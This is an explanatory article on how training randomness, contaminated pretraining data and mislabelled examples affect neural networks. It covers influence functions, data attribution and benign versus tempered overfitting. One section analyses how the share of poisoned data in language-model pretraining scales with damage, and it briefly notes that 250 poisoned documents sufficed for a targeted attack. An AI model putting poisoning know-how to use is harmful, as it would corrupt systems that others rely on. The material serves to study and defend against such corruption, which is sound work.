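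### Equal test scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that the finished networks often behave differently in use, which is why the variation between training runs matters. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data like the training data but differ on other data. The step function in the first section, trained only on points below 0.5, is a small example.

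D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They tested the resulting networks on ordinary images, on strongly altered versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photos of objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
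| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones. On ObjectNet their scores were similar, but two copies gave different answers for 50.9% of the images, compared with 24.5% for ordinary images of the same classes. Some of that increase is expected because two copies can be wrong about the same image in different ways.

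The team found the same problem in a system that detects eye disease. They compared ten versions that differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The versions' results varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

Language models differ between seeds too. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, as they learned to use context, even though every run kept improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as different as they had begun. The runs disagreed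 most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, which carry much of a sentence's content.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy even between models with 1.3 billion parameters that were trained on data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

### What carries over to a retrained network

A test result applies only to the set of weights that was tested. If a developer retrains the network, even with the same program and data, the new network may have the same accuracy but lack a property that the old one had.

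In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST with different seeds and measured how much their provable robustness varied. They ran a verification program on 100 test images per network. For each image, the program tried to prove that no change of up to 0.007 in each pixel value could alter the network's answer. Accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some of this spread may come from differences in how hard the networks were to analyse, because the program stopped after five minutes per image and an image without a proof might still be safe.

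Choosing the best of the ten networks does not reliably solve the problem. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for MNIST, but it fell as low as 0.31 for one size of change in networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars.

A researcher who wants to judge a training method can reduce the effect of this variation by averaging the scores of several runs. If the standard deviation is 28.9 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 9 points. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements of 2 to 10 points in provable robustness, and none gave a confidence interval. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar point about medical imaging, where variation between seeds means that more evidence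 is needed to show that one model is better than another.

A developer can also average the outputs of several networks, which together are called an ensemble. Suppose each network's error has a part that all of them share and an independent part. Averaging four networks cuts the variance of the independent part to a quarter but leaves the shared part unchanged, so ensembles work best when their members differ. Kwok and colleagues found that the more the internal values of two ResNet-20 copies had diverged, the more accurate the pair was as an ensemble, but this did not hold for the vision transformers they fine-tuned.

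Networks from repeated training runs tend to share the effects of systematic errors in the data. For example, an ensemble of Larson and Leach's 45 document classifiers would still classify every placeholder page in their test set as an advertisement.

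## How far a small share of bad data moves a model

Repeated training runs share the effects of bad data, and for the simplest models an exact formula gives the size of those effects.

### An exact answer for a straight line

Take a model with one weight, w, that predicts y = wx. It has three training examples, with x = 1, 2 and 3 and correct labels 1, 2 and 3. Least squares picks the w that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

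w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x²).

With the correct labels, w = 14/14 = 1. If someone records the last label as 4, w = (1 + 4 + 12)/14 = 17/14, or about 1.21. If they record it as 5, w = 20/14, or about 1.43. Doubling the error doubles the shift, from 3/14 to 6/14, and the effects of errors in several labels add up. An error of 1 in the first label would move w by only 1/14, because points closer to zero have less leverage on the line.

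The mean squared error of the predictions, measured against the correct labels, is (w − 1)² × 14/3. This is about 0.21 when the last label is 4 and 0.86 when it is 5, so doubling the label error quadruples the mean squared error.

The shift in w is exactly proportional to the error only when the error is in a label. If the last x is recorded as 4 instead of 3, w falls to 17/21, a shift of −0.19. If it is recorded as 5, the error is twice as large, but w falls to 20/30, a shift of −0.33, which is less than double.

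### The influence formula

A neural network has no such formula for its best weights, but a small amount of contamination still has a nearly linear effect if the loss is smooth. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) treat the training data as a mixture, with a share ε from a bad source and the rest from a clean one. The loss is then

L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_bad(θ),

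where θ again stands for all the weights. If θ₀ minimises the clean loss, the mixture moves the minimum by approximately

θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g, where g = ∇L_bad(θ₀) − ∇L_clean(θ₀).

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The difference g measures how strongly the bad data pull on the weights compared with the clean data. The clean gradient is zero at θ₀, so g is the gradient of the bad data. The Hessian H contains the curvatures of the clean loss, and multiplying g by the inverse H⁻¹ amounts to dividing the pull by the curvature. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

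The formula follows because the total gradient is zero at the new minimum. Moving the weights by a small amount δ changes the clean gradient by about Hδ, and the bad data contribute about εg. Setting Hδ + εg to zero gives δ = −εH⁻¹g.

The straight-line example provides a check on the formula. Let the bad source be the same three examples with the last label recorded as 4, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. Then H = 14/3 and g = −1, so the formula gives a shift in w of 3ε/14. With ε = 1, all the data come from the bad source and w is 17/14, as before. With ε = 0.1, w is about 1.02.

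In a model with many weights, bad data can move some weights much further than others, depending on the curvature of the loss. Suppose the bad data pull equally hard on two weights, with g = 1 for each, but the loss has curvature 100 for one and 0.01 for the other. The first weight moves by 0.01ε and the second by 100ε. The second moves further because the clean data constrain it only weakly.

### Why the damage should grow as the square

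At the bottom of a valley the ground is level, so a small step sideways hardly changes the height. For the same reason, a small shift away from θ₀ raises the clean loss in proportion to the square of the shift. Since the shift is proportional to ε, the damage is approximately

½ ε² gᵀ H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ g,

where G contains the curvatures of the loss on clean test data. In the example with two weights, if G equals H, the stiff weight adds 0.005ε² to the loss and the loose one adds 50ε².

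Halder and colleagues prove that this quadratic law holds for small ε under four conditions. The losses must be analytic (very smooth). The clean training loss must have a minimum at θ₀ with positive curvature in every direction, and the test loss must have a minimum at the same point. The bad data must also shift the weights. Under these conditions the damage can contain only whole-number powers of ε, starting with ε². If the test loss has a nonzero slope at θ₀, the damage also includes a term proportional to ε.

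The exponent determines how much a developer gains by cleaning the data. If damage is proportional to ε^a, the benefit varies enormously with a:

| Exponent a | Effect on damage of cutting contamination 100-fold | Cut in contamination needed to reduce damage 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 times less | about 3-fold |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times less | about 5-fold |
| 1 | 100 times less | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 10 times less | 100-fold |

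When the exponent is 2, a small share of bad data does almost no harm, so moderate cleaning is enough, but when it is 0.5, even the last traces are worth removing.

### What happened in real training runs

Halder and colleagues trained OLMo-style language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. They added two kinds of bad data, both written as conversations between a user and an assistant. The user's message contained one unusual character repeated ten times, and the assistant replied with either random characters or a French translation of an English document. They kept all the clean documents and inserted the bad ones at random places between them.

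Their measure of damage was perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 20. For each poison rate they calculated

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1,

after the same amount of training. This measures general quality, so it says little about targeted attacks. For one such attack, the AI company Anthropic found that 250 poisoned documents were enough in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

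The results fitted a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, but a was generally not a whole number. It was close to 1 early in training. It then rose above 1 in the larger models and fell towards 0 in the smaller ones, where the damage depended less and less on the amount of bad data. At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher for larger models, so bad data can damage a larger model more at high poison rates and less at low ones.

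Random variation between runs may make these fits less accurate at low rates. In the 300-million-parameter models of the previous section, the loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.008. If the variation here is similar, two clean runs would typically differ by about 1% in perplexity, and a single pair of runs could not reliably measure smaller damage.

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues also found an effect closer to proportional than to quadratic. They trained GPT-2-sized models (124 million parameters) on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Four times as much noise therefore caused about five times the increase in loss, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.2, although this estimate is imprecise because it comes from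 two rounded figures.

### A possible explanation: directions with almost no curvature

Halder and colleagues look for the cause in the flat directions of the loss, where bad data can move the weights furthest. They begin with a linear regression simple enough to solve exactly. Each example carries information about only one weight, and a few examples are far larger than the rest. The chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), a heavy tail because it shrinks slowly as t grows. The analyst clips the most extreme values, choosing the clipping level that does the least harm at each poison rate.

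The exponent in this model is 2 − 2/q when there are many examples per weight and q/(q + 2) when there are few. For q = 2, these are 1 and 0.5. When data are plentiful, every weight receives a few bad examples among many good ones, so it moves only slightly. Most weights receive no bad examples when data are scarce, but those that do have too little good data to outweigh them and end up badly wrong. Simulations matched both exponents.

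Training time links this to language models. Here, training time T is the sum of all the learning rates so far. In a direction with curvature λ, gradient descent has covered a share 1 − e^(−λT) of the distance to the minimum after time T. This share is 99% when λT = 5 and 1% when λT = 0.01. Training therefore works like a cut-off that moves into flatter directions as T grows.

In a 168-million-parameter model, Halder and colleagues estimated that the share of directions with curvature below a small value x is proportional to about x^0.33. Each tenfold drop in x only roughly halves the number of directions that remain, so however long training lasts, there are always flatter directions still to reach. They assume that, as a result, the part of the clean signal still to be learned shrinks as T^(−β), while the influence of the bad data grows as T^γ. Two of the terms in the damage are then proportional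 to

ε T^(γ − β) and ε² T^(2γ).

These are equal when T is proportional to ε^(−1/(β + γ)), and the damage is then proportional to ε^a, where a = 2β/(β + γ). If β = 1 and γ = 0.5, a is 1.33. In smaller models, they argue, the dominant term instead comes from the mismatch between the training and test losses.

This argument doesn't fully match the experiment, because the crossover time depends on ε but the experiment compared all poison rates after the same amount of training. At any fixed time, the formula is a multiple of ε plus a multiple of ε². If both multiples are positive, the slope on a logarithmic plot must lie between 1 and 2. For instance, ε + 10ε² has a slope of 1.09 at ε = 1% and 1.5 at ε = 10%. An exponent between 1 and 2 could therefore come from the sum of these two terms over a limited range of ε, but an exponent below 1 needs further explanation. Halder and colleagues assume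 that their training runs ended near the crossover, and present the heavy-tail account as a plausible mechanism that still needs testing. They also warn that the law may change at very low poison rates.

### The kind of bad data matters

Random tokens do little harm relative to their number. Ru and colleagues suggest this is because gibberish almost never begins like real text, so a model can learn to treat the two separately. In the influence formula, such data may move the weights a long way, but mostly in directions where G is small, which hardly affect predictions on clean text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) proposes that odd or irrelevant text does little harm to language models, but that they are harmed by text that gives a wrong answer in a familiar context.

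Noise can also do harm that the average loss doesn't show. When Ru and colleagues concentrated the noise on a narrower range of tokens, the loss on clean text was lower than with evenly spread noise. Yet a simple classifier built on the model's internal values averaged 69.8% on four text classification tasks, compared with 71.1% for evenly spread noise at the same 5% rate.

Some noise makes training fail altogether, and no smooth formula applies in those cases. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model four times with 15% noise, changing only the random seed. The loss shot up and stayed high in two runs and remained stable in the other two. Training a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. At each model size, none of the 20 runs on clean data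 failed.

The most harmful noise consisted of only five different tokens, inserted repeatedly between the real ones. Noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, closer to what Ru and colleagues used, caused far fewer failures. Adding layers made failure much more likely, but adding width made little difference. For a deep model, then, the share of bad data may determine only how likely a run is to fail, and the seed determines whether a particular run fails.

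### Tracing an output back to its training examples

A developer who finds a wrong output can use training-data attribution to look for the training examples that caused it. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see how the output changes, but testing every example this way would take one training run per example. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces them to Hampel's 1974 work on statistics that withstand bad data.

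An influence function is the earlier formula applied to a single example. Its score for a training example and a query, such as a sentence the model produced, is

∇ℓ(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(example),

where ℓ is the loss on one item. The product H⁻¹∇ℓ(example), divided by the number of examples, estimates how the weights would move if the example were absent. Multiplying by the query's gradient turns this movement into a change in the query's loss. A large positive score means that the loss would rise without the example, so the example supported the output.

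The formula gives only an estimate, even for a straight line. With the last label recorded as 4, it predicts that removing that example would lower w by 0.077. The true change is 0.214, from 17/14 back to 1. The formula keeps the curvature fixed at 14, but this example supplies 9 of those units, so removing it leaves only 5. In a large dataset, each example usually supplies a tiny share of the curvature, so keeping it fixed causes almost no error.

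*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test data attribution methods. One checks whether a method's scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. The other checks whether the method gives its highest scores to examples already known to support an output.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used the second approach but confirmed by retraining that the examples mattered. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without any sentence containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They then ranked the training sentences with three versions of influence functions and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern or fact.

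The best result was 86%, for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the model trained on the most text reached at most 30%. A simple keyword search found the right sentences for these pronouns every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were related to the question. With one method, 66% of the top ten sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. An auditor looking for the source of a false statement could easily get a list of sentences that are on the right topic but do not contain the statement.

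These models are very small by current standards. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In that study, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55% of cases.

### Why influence estimates go wrong

The influence formula requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, but a neural network's loss curves downwards in some directions and is almost flat in others, especially if the network has enough weights to fit every label. Dividing by a curvature near zero gives a very large shift, and dividing by a negative one reverses the shift's direction. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which replaces H with an approximation that has no negative curvatures and adds a constant to every curvature. If the constant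 is 0.1, a curvature of 0.001 becomes 0.101, and its inverse drops from 1,000 to about 10. These changes make the calculation work, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the result no longer estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining.

Unfinished training causes a separate problem. The formula describes how a minimum moves when the data change, but developers usually stop training before the network reaches a minimum. With more training, the weights would have kept moving even on unchanged data, and a calculation at the final weights does not separate that movement from the effect of an example.

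The Hessian is also far too large to use directly. For a model with 124 million weights, it has about 15 million billion entries, so every practical method approximates it. In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, the version that ignored curvature altogether was consistently the weakest.

Even the true effect of one example is hard to measure, because retraining adds its own random variation. *LoRIF* (2026) averages out this variation over 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked a different example. Single-example scores can also fail to show the effect of a group. If ten documents repeat the same error, removing any one may change almost nothing, even though removing all ten removes the error.

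A newer method differentiates through the training run itself, so it does not need to assume that training reached a minimum. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate exactly how the final output responds to a tiny change in the weight given to each training example. They fix the model's initial parameters and the data order so that only the data can change the result. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation per query is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data, because the method adds up the effects of the individual examples. In standard tests, the predictions came very close to the results of retraining.

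The method still works only if training responds smoothly to changes in the data, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the method's validity depends on the training recipe. Its result also applies only to one run, with one set of starting weights and one data order. A developer who retrains with another seed may find that different examples matter most.

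## What networks do with wrong labels they have memorised

The influence formula assumes that the data hold the weights near a well-defined minimum. A large network can instead fit every wrong label exactly. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly shuffled labels, and the networks still reached perfect accuracy on the training images. Random labels have no connection with the images, so the networks could only have memorised them.

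Networks that memorise a moderate share of wrong labels often still do well on new examples. This was a puzzle for learning theory. As Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) recall in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classical theory predicted that a method that fits noisy data perfectly would do no better on new data than a random function.

Labels that are always wrong affect a network differently from random ones. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a network with about 670,000 weights on the handwritten digits in MNIST. With completely random labels, its accuracy on new images was 10.1%, about the same as guessing. When they replaced every label with a randomly chosen wrong digit, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Each label then reliably indicated a digit that the image did not show, and the network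 learned to avoid the right answer.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The harm from a memorised error depends on how far its effect spreads. Suppose ten points at x = 0, 1, 2, …, 9 all have a true value of 0, but the value at x = 4 is recorded as 1. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines confines the error to the region between x = 3 and x = 5. A polynomial with ten coefficients can also pass through all ten points, but its value at x = 0.5 is about −3.3, an error more than three times as large as the one in the data.

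Mallinar and colleagues distinguish three types of overfitting by what happens as the training set grows while the share of wrong labels stays the same. For two equally common classes, the types are as follows.

| Type | Clean test error tends to |
|---|---|
| Benign | 0 |
| Tempered | a value between 0 and 50% |
| Catastrophic | 50%, the same as guessing |

When the task is to predict a number, catastrophic overfitting means that the error grows without limit, as it does for polynomials with one coefficient per data point.

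The nearest-neighbour rule is a simple case of tempered overfitting. It gives each new input the recorded label of the closest training example, so it reproduces every training label, right or wrong. With enough data, the closest example almost always has the same true label as the new input. If 20% of the recorded labels are flipped at random, the rule is then wrong 20% of the time, and adding more data doesn't reduce the error.

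The rule's error looks larger if the test labels are equally noisy. The rule then disagrees with a test label when exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

A majority vote among several neighbours reduces the clean error to about 10% with three neighbours and 2% with nine. If the number of neighbours grows slowly with the data, the error tends to 0, but the rule no longer reproduces every training label.

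Some rules memorise wrong labels and still predict correctly almost everywhere else. One such rule predicts from a weighted average of all the labels, with weights that grow without limit as the distance to an example shrinks. At a mislabelled example, the wrong label has infinite weight, so the rule predicts it. A tiny distance away, the correct labels around it have more weight in total. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) proves that the error of such a rule, measured against correct labels, can tend to 0 for any noise level below one half. The wrong predictions are then confined to tiny regions around the mislabelled examples, though these regions still matter for adversarial risk.

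### How ordinary networks behave

Mallinar and colleagues tested which kind of overfitting ordinary networks show. They sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, flipped various shares of the labels, and trained large image classifiers until the classifiers fitted every label. As the training set grew, the clean error settled above 0, and each extra percentage point of wrong labels added about one point to it. They found tempered overfitting even in an artificial task with ten-dimensional inputs where the right answer was always the same. None of their datasets was very large, and they leave open whether networks overfit differently on other tasks.

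Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved part of this pattern on that artificial task for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained until they fit every label. With a single input number and plenty of data, the clean error is proportional to the share η of wrong labels. The proof assumes that training ends at a local minimum of the problem of fitting all the labels with the smallest possible weights. Existing theory guarantees only a weaker condition, under which the clean error lies between constant multiples of η⁵ and √η. For η = 1%, these bounds are 0.00000001% and 10%, ignoring the constants, so the weaker result barely narrows down the clean error.

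The same networks overfit benignly if the inputs have enough dimensions and η is small. Random points in a space of very high dimension are almost at right angles to each other, so a network can fit one mislabelled example with hardly any effect elsewhere. The proof requires the number of dimensions to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples, which is 250,000 dimensions for 500 examples. In experiments, the change from tempered to benign was gradual and appeared with far fewer dimensions than that. Photo collections have far too few dimensions for the proof to apply. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images of only 3,072 numbers each.

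Small design details can matter too. Kornowski and colleagues showed that a network with two hidden units and no biases overfits catastrophically if even one label is wrong. To fit the wrong label, at least one unit must lower the score. The other unit is off for half of all possible inputs, so the score cannot rise above 0 on that half.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that the error of deep networks against noisy labels tends to 2η(1 − η), as for the nearest-neighbour rule, so their error against clean labels tends to η. The proof covers both the smallest network that fits the data and a network drawn at random from all those that fit. If the label errors depend on the input, the paper proves only an upper limit on the error against noisy labels, which is 39% for η = 20%.

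The result applies only to networks with at least 16 layers and weights of 0 or 1, and it requires that a much smaller network be able to produce the true labels. It does not involve gradient descent, so it shows what is typical of networks that fit the data rather than what training finds. *Deep lifts* (2026) extends the study of randomly drawn networks to predicting numbers. Its limit on the error includes a term proportional to the share of corrupted labels, and holds even if an adversary chooses which labels to alter.

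### Why the damage is proportional

For a smooth fit with a well-defined minimum, theory predicts damage proportional to the square of the share of bad data. The difference comes from how the two kinds of fit spread an error. Suppose every input's true label is +1, but a share η of the labels are recorded as −1.

A model that predicts a constant learns the average label, 1 − 2η. It is off by 2η everywhere, so its mean squared error is 4η². The nearest-neighbour rule is off by 2 on a share η of inputs and right on the rest, so its mean squared error is 4η. If η is 1%, these errors are 0.0004 and 0.04, a hundredfold difference. The constant also has the right sign as long as η is below one half, so it classifies every input correctly.

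Mallinar and colleagues derived a similar proportionality for kernel regression, a method that very wide networks resemble. For the version that corresponds to ReLU networks, fitting the noise adds an error of about σ²/d, where σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the dimension of the data. More data does not remove this error, so with ten dimensions about a tenth of the noise variance remains. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, and their simulations agreed with it.

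### Double descent

In many experiments with noisy labels, clean test error first falls as networks get larger, then rises, then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit every training example.

The polynomial with ten coefficients is at its threshold. Only one passes through all ten points, and it has to swing wildly to reach the wrong point. With more coefficients, infinitely many polynomials fit, and a suitable fitting method can choose one that swings less. Similarly, a network far beyond the threshold can fit the wrong labels with less disturbance elsewhere. The wrong labels can still do harm. The large classifiers that Mallinar and colleagues trained could fit every label, but their clean error was still close to the share of wrong labels.

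Umar and colleagues compared the hidden layers of networks trained with and without label noise. In very large networks, either network's hidden layers could almost be predicted from the other's, although their test errors differed. This suggests that much of the damage from label noise arises near the output, and that the earlier layers still contain the information needed for correct answers.

### A correct rule behind wrong answers

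Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, looked for such hidden knowledge in a task with a known rule. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. Half of the 12,769 possible pairs formed the training set, and 30% served as a test set with correct answers. Liu and Lu replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones.

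Even when 80% of the labels are wrong, the data still support the true rule, because the wrong labels are spread evenly over 112 answers. The right answer is therefore 28 times as common as any particular wrong one.

The network had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units, usually ReLU, and one output for each of the 113 possible answers. Training ran for 200,000 steps, each using the whole training set. The larger networks soon fitted every training answer, including the wrong ones, but their test accuracy improved only much later, a delay called "grokking". Liu and Lu found double descent with several optimisers, noise levels and arithmetic operations. Beyond the threshold, larger networks did at least as well on the test set. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards 0 during training, moved the threshold to larger sizes.

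At high noise levels the networks' test answers were poor, but their weights contained the rule in the form of waves. Suppose a hidden unit's input weights follow cosine waves over the numbers 0 to 112, so that it receives cos A from the first number and cos B from the second. If the unit squares its total, the result includes the term

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The part cos(A + B) depends only on the sum of the two numbers, and it stays the same if the sum changes by 113, so the division by 113 takes care of itself. Combining many such units cancels the unwanted terms and gives the right answer the highest score. Mathematicians had already worked out this solution for units that square their input. ReLU units have no known exact solution, but Liu and Lu suspected that they used something similar, and filtered each trained network as follows:

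1. Break each hidden unit's output weights into waves of different frequencies and find the strongest.
2. Keep only that frequency in the unit's output weights and in both sets of input weights.
3. Run the network with the filtered weights.

After this filtering, networks trained with 80% wrong answers were almost perfect on the test set. A network built from the discarded frequencies reproduced many of the wrong training answers and contributed little to correct answers on new pairs. Liu and Lu also replaced ReLU with squaring in the trained networks. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, and the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong answers.

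They also tried a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its last layer raised its test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong training answers that it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

The filter needs no correct labels, but its designer has to know that the rule is periodic. Liu and Lu also tested a general method that keeps the units with the largest possible effect on the output and removes the rest. It helped much less than the filter, because the rule and the memorised errors are spread over the same units. For a task whose rule nobody knows, the experiment therefore suggests that a network may contain a correct rule, but it provides no reliable way to extract it.

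Image networks give some evidence of the same effect. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, built simple classifiers from the values in each hidden layer, using only the corrupted training labels. In most cases, the classifier for at least one layer was more accurate on new images than the network itself. They could often give the network some of this accuracy by changing only the weights of its final layer, without further training. But not all of the accuracy came from training. In some early layers of one network, the classifier was more accurate before any training than the network ever became, at least when many labels were wrong.

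### Whether right or wrong labels come first

Researchers have generally found that networks learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes saw this on MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong. After five passes through the data, the network gave the true digit for 96.3% of the mislabelled training images. Memorisation began after about 11 passes and was half complete after 18.

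In the modular-arithmetic task, Liu and Lu found the reverse. Accuracy on the wrong training answers rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the right ones, especially when few answers were wrong. In their explanation, the wrong answers at first pull the weights partly against the right ones, but the combined step still lowers the loss on both groups. Because the wrong group is smaller, its improvement per example can be larger.

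Their training method probably explains part of the disagreement. Every step used the whole training set, so every wrong label influenced every update. With small batches, a step that helps the network memorise the errors in one batch usually doesn't help it memorise those in the next. Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches. The task may matter too. Images of the same digit resemble each other, so learning one correct label helps the network classify other images from the start. In modular arithmetic, the network gets no such help until it finds the rule, long after it has memorised the training set.

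Liu and Lu report the same early order on MNIST, but their figures are weak evidence for it. With 5% wrong labels, the network matched the recorded label for 10.87% of mislabelled images and 2.86% of correctly labelled ones after the first step. If it also gave the true digit for 2.86% of the mislabelled images, it would match a random wrong label on one ninth of the rest, which is 10.8% of all mislabelled images. Chance therefore accounts for the whole difference. One step later, the network matched the recorded label for 46.29% of correctly labelled images and 6.47% of mislabelled ones.

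### Measuring memorisation

The obvious measure of memorisation is the share of mislabelled training examples for which the network gives the recorded wrong label. As the MNIST figures show, this share can be well above 0 by chance. Baygorrea and Gomes propose a measure from information theory that avoids the problem:

I(prediction; recorded label | true label) / H(recorded label | true label).

The denominator is the uncertainty that remains about the recorded label once the true label is known. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty the prediction removes. The ratio is 0 if predictions give no information about the particular errors and 1 if they give complete information. At the end of training with randomly chosen wrong labels, it was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training images. On new images with fresh random errors, it was at most about 0.03, as expected, because the network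 had not been trained on those errors.

The same method splits the information in a network's predictions into information about the true classes and information about the particular errors. If a network has fully memorised a training set with ten classes and 20% random wrong labels, the split is about 59% to 41%. With 80% wrong labels, 98% of the information concerns the errors. The new measure rose and fell almost exactly with the simple share. Both require the true labels, so they are more useful to researchers than to a developer with a faulty dataset.

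Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, instead calculate each training example's gradient, which describes how the loss on that example changes with the weights of the last layer. They then measure how many directions these gradients are spread over. This number, the effective rank, is 10 if the gradients are spread equally over ten directions and about 1.4 if 90% of their variation lies in one direction and 10% in another. Correctly labelled examples tend to share directions, whereas random errors add new ones.

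The effective rank rose while networks memorised wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. In one set of runs, its peak averaged 28.9 with clean labels and 97.1 with 60% wrong labels. Bathula and Joshi ranked the examples by how much each one raised the effective rank at the peak. Between 69% and 96% of the top 100 were mislabelled in tests with artificial noise, and about 94% in a collection with mistakes by real annotators. This ranking needs no true labels, so it could help a developer choose which examples to recheck, although the developer can only be certain of the peak after training has passed it.

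### Early stopping and noise-robust training

If a network learns the correct pattern first, a developer can stop training before it memorises the errors. In the experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, classifiers whose training was stopped at the best moment came close to benign behaviour. However, a developer without clean test labels has to guess when to stop.

Baygorrea and Gomes compared ways of choosing when to stop training on MNIST. One method measures accuracy on 1,000 held-out images whose labels are as noisy as the training labels. This works for random errors because a more accurate rule still matches more of the noisy labels. Another method, Label Wave, needs no held-out data. It tracks how many training predictions change from one pass to the next and stops training when this number reaches its first low point. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points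 of accuracy each method lost compared with stopping at the best moment.

| Wrong labels | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy after 200 passes | Loss with noisy held-out labels | Loss with Label Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Stopping when the training loss levelled off was hardly better than training to the end. Baygorrea and Gomes's own rule, based on the spread of the predicted probabilities, worked well with up to 40% wrong labels but lost 31 points at 60%. A stopping rule that works at one noise level may therefore fail at another.

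These results come from a small network and simple images. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) hypothesises that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy gain nothing from early stopping, even with extensive label noise. Existing theory suggests that shallow networks do benefit. Even if the hypothesis is right, the wrong labels may still do harm, because it implies only that the error is lowest at the end of training. A developer can find out whether early stopping helps a particular network by checking copies saved during training against held-out labels.

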